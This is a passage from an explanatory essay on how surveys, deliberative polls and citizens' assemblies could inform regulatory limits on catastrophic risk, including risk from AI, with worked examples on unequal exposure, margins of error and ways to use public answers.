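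Majorities can also accept risks that fall mainly on other people. Suppose that a system would benefit everyone in a region but expose 5% of residents to a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death. The average risk would be 1 in 20,000, so the system could pass a popular vote and would look acceptable under Britain's upper bound of 1 in 10,000. But the exposed residents would face ten times that bound. Regulators can address this by applying the limit to the people most at risk instead of to the average. They can also set stricter limits for people who can't easily protect themselves. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A survey could support this approach by reporting the most exposed group's answers separately, but it would need to recruit extra people from that group, because a sample of 1,000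 would otherwise include only about 50, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

This problem is hardest to solve for people abroad and people not yet born. Australians are about 0.3% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe would also affect people elsewhere. Researchers can survey more countries, as Krügel and Uhl did with eight, but they would then have to decide how to combine the answers. Weighting by population would give India and China more than a third of the total, while giving each country one vote would count Iceland as much as India.

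No one can survey future generations. Parliaments and regulators don't represent them either, as defenders of surveys can point out, but a survey still adds no authority to a limit on extinction risk, where authority is most lacking. Setting that limit would need a separate argument about what living people owe to those who come later.

### Giving people time to think

Deliberative methods try to make answers better informed. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer. Its members, chosen by lot, write joint recommendations and explain their reasons.

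The table compares the methods using typical sizes. The margins of error are for a yes-or-no question and assume simple random samples.

| Method | People | Time each person spends | Margin of error | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey | 3,000 | Minutes | 2 points | Each person's limit |
| Deliberative poll | 500 | Hours to a weekend | 4 points | How limits change with information |
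| Citizens' assembly | 100 | Several days | 10 points | Recommendations with reasons |

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll about AI chatbots with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants thought that, as long as users were told, chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers and to behave in human-like ways. This shows that ordinary people in several countries can work through a fairly technical subject and attach conditions to their approval. A slider wouldn't record those conditions. The questions were about how chatbots should behave, so the poll doesn't show whether participants could agree on a probability. Meta also had a commercial interest in the subject, so an exercise to set a limit on risk would need a more independent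 sponsor.

The British workshops on self-driving cars showed that discussion doesn't always change people's minds. They were better at revealing what mattered to people, such as obeying the rules of the road, than at producing a numerical limit on risk.

Deliberation has its own framing problem, because the organisers choose the reading material and the speakers. A group that hears from Nate Soares for an hour may choose a stricter limit than one that hears from a sceptic of AI risk. Confident participants can also sway the others during discussion. Organisers can reduce both problems by having opposing experts approve the material and by collecting the final answers privately. They should also have a comparison group answer twice without discussion, so they can tell what the discussion changed.

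The two approaches work better together. Researchers could give the delay slider to a large sample, then invite a few hundred of those respondents, chosen at random, to a deliberative poll and ask them again. If the median remaining risk stayed near 0.5%, the quick survey would look more trustworthy. If it moved to 0.05% or 5%, the original figure would mostly have measured first impressions.

### Three ways to use the answers

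A regulator could set the limit directly from survey answers by turning the median, or perhaps a level that 80% of people accept, into a rule. This requires a calibrated measure of tolerance, reliable risk estimates on the same scale, and a justification for letting the sample decide for everyone in danger. A hospital choosing the cut-off for its own screening program might come close to meeting these requirements, but none of them is met for catastrophic risk from AI.

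Survey answers could instead be used to check a limit that experts propose, which is a less demanding use. Suppose a panel proposes a maximum risk of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) per decade for a defined catastrophe. Researchers then measure the public's limit using several equivalent wordings. If the median ranges from 0.5% to 2%, the proposal is stricter than the typical person's limit under every wording, so the imprecision doesn't affect the result. If it ranges from 1 in 10 million to 2%, the check is inconclusive. If every median is below 1 in 1,000, the panel should have to tighten its proposal or explain publicly why it disagrees. The experts would remain responsible for the limit, much as the FDA remained responsible for approving a device after seeing what risks patients would accept.

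The answers can also show where the public disagrees, even when they are too unstable to set a numerical limit. An average limit of 1% could mean that nearly everyone would accept about 1%, or that half would accept 2% and half would refuse any risk. In the second case, a rule set at the average would expose half the population to a risk they reject.

The reasons behind those refusals matter as much as their number. Some people might accept the risk if independent inspectors could stop a release, and others if the benefits reached poorer countries. A government could act on either condition without changing the limit. Others might think no company has the right to take the gamble at all, and lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would not address their objection.
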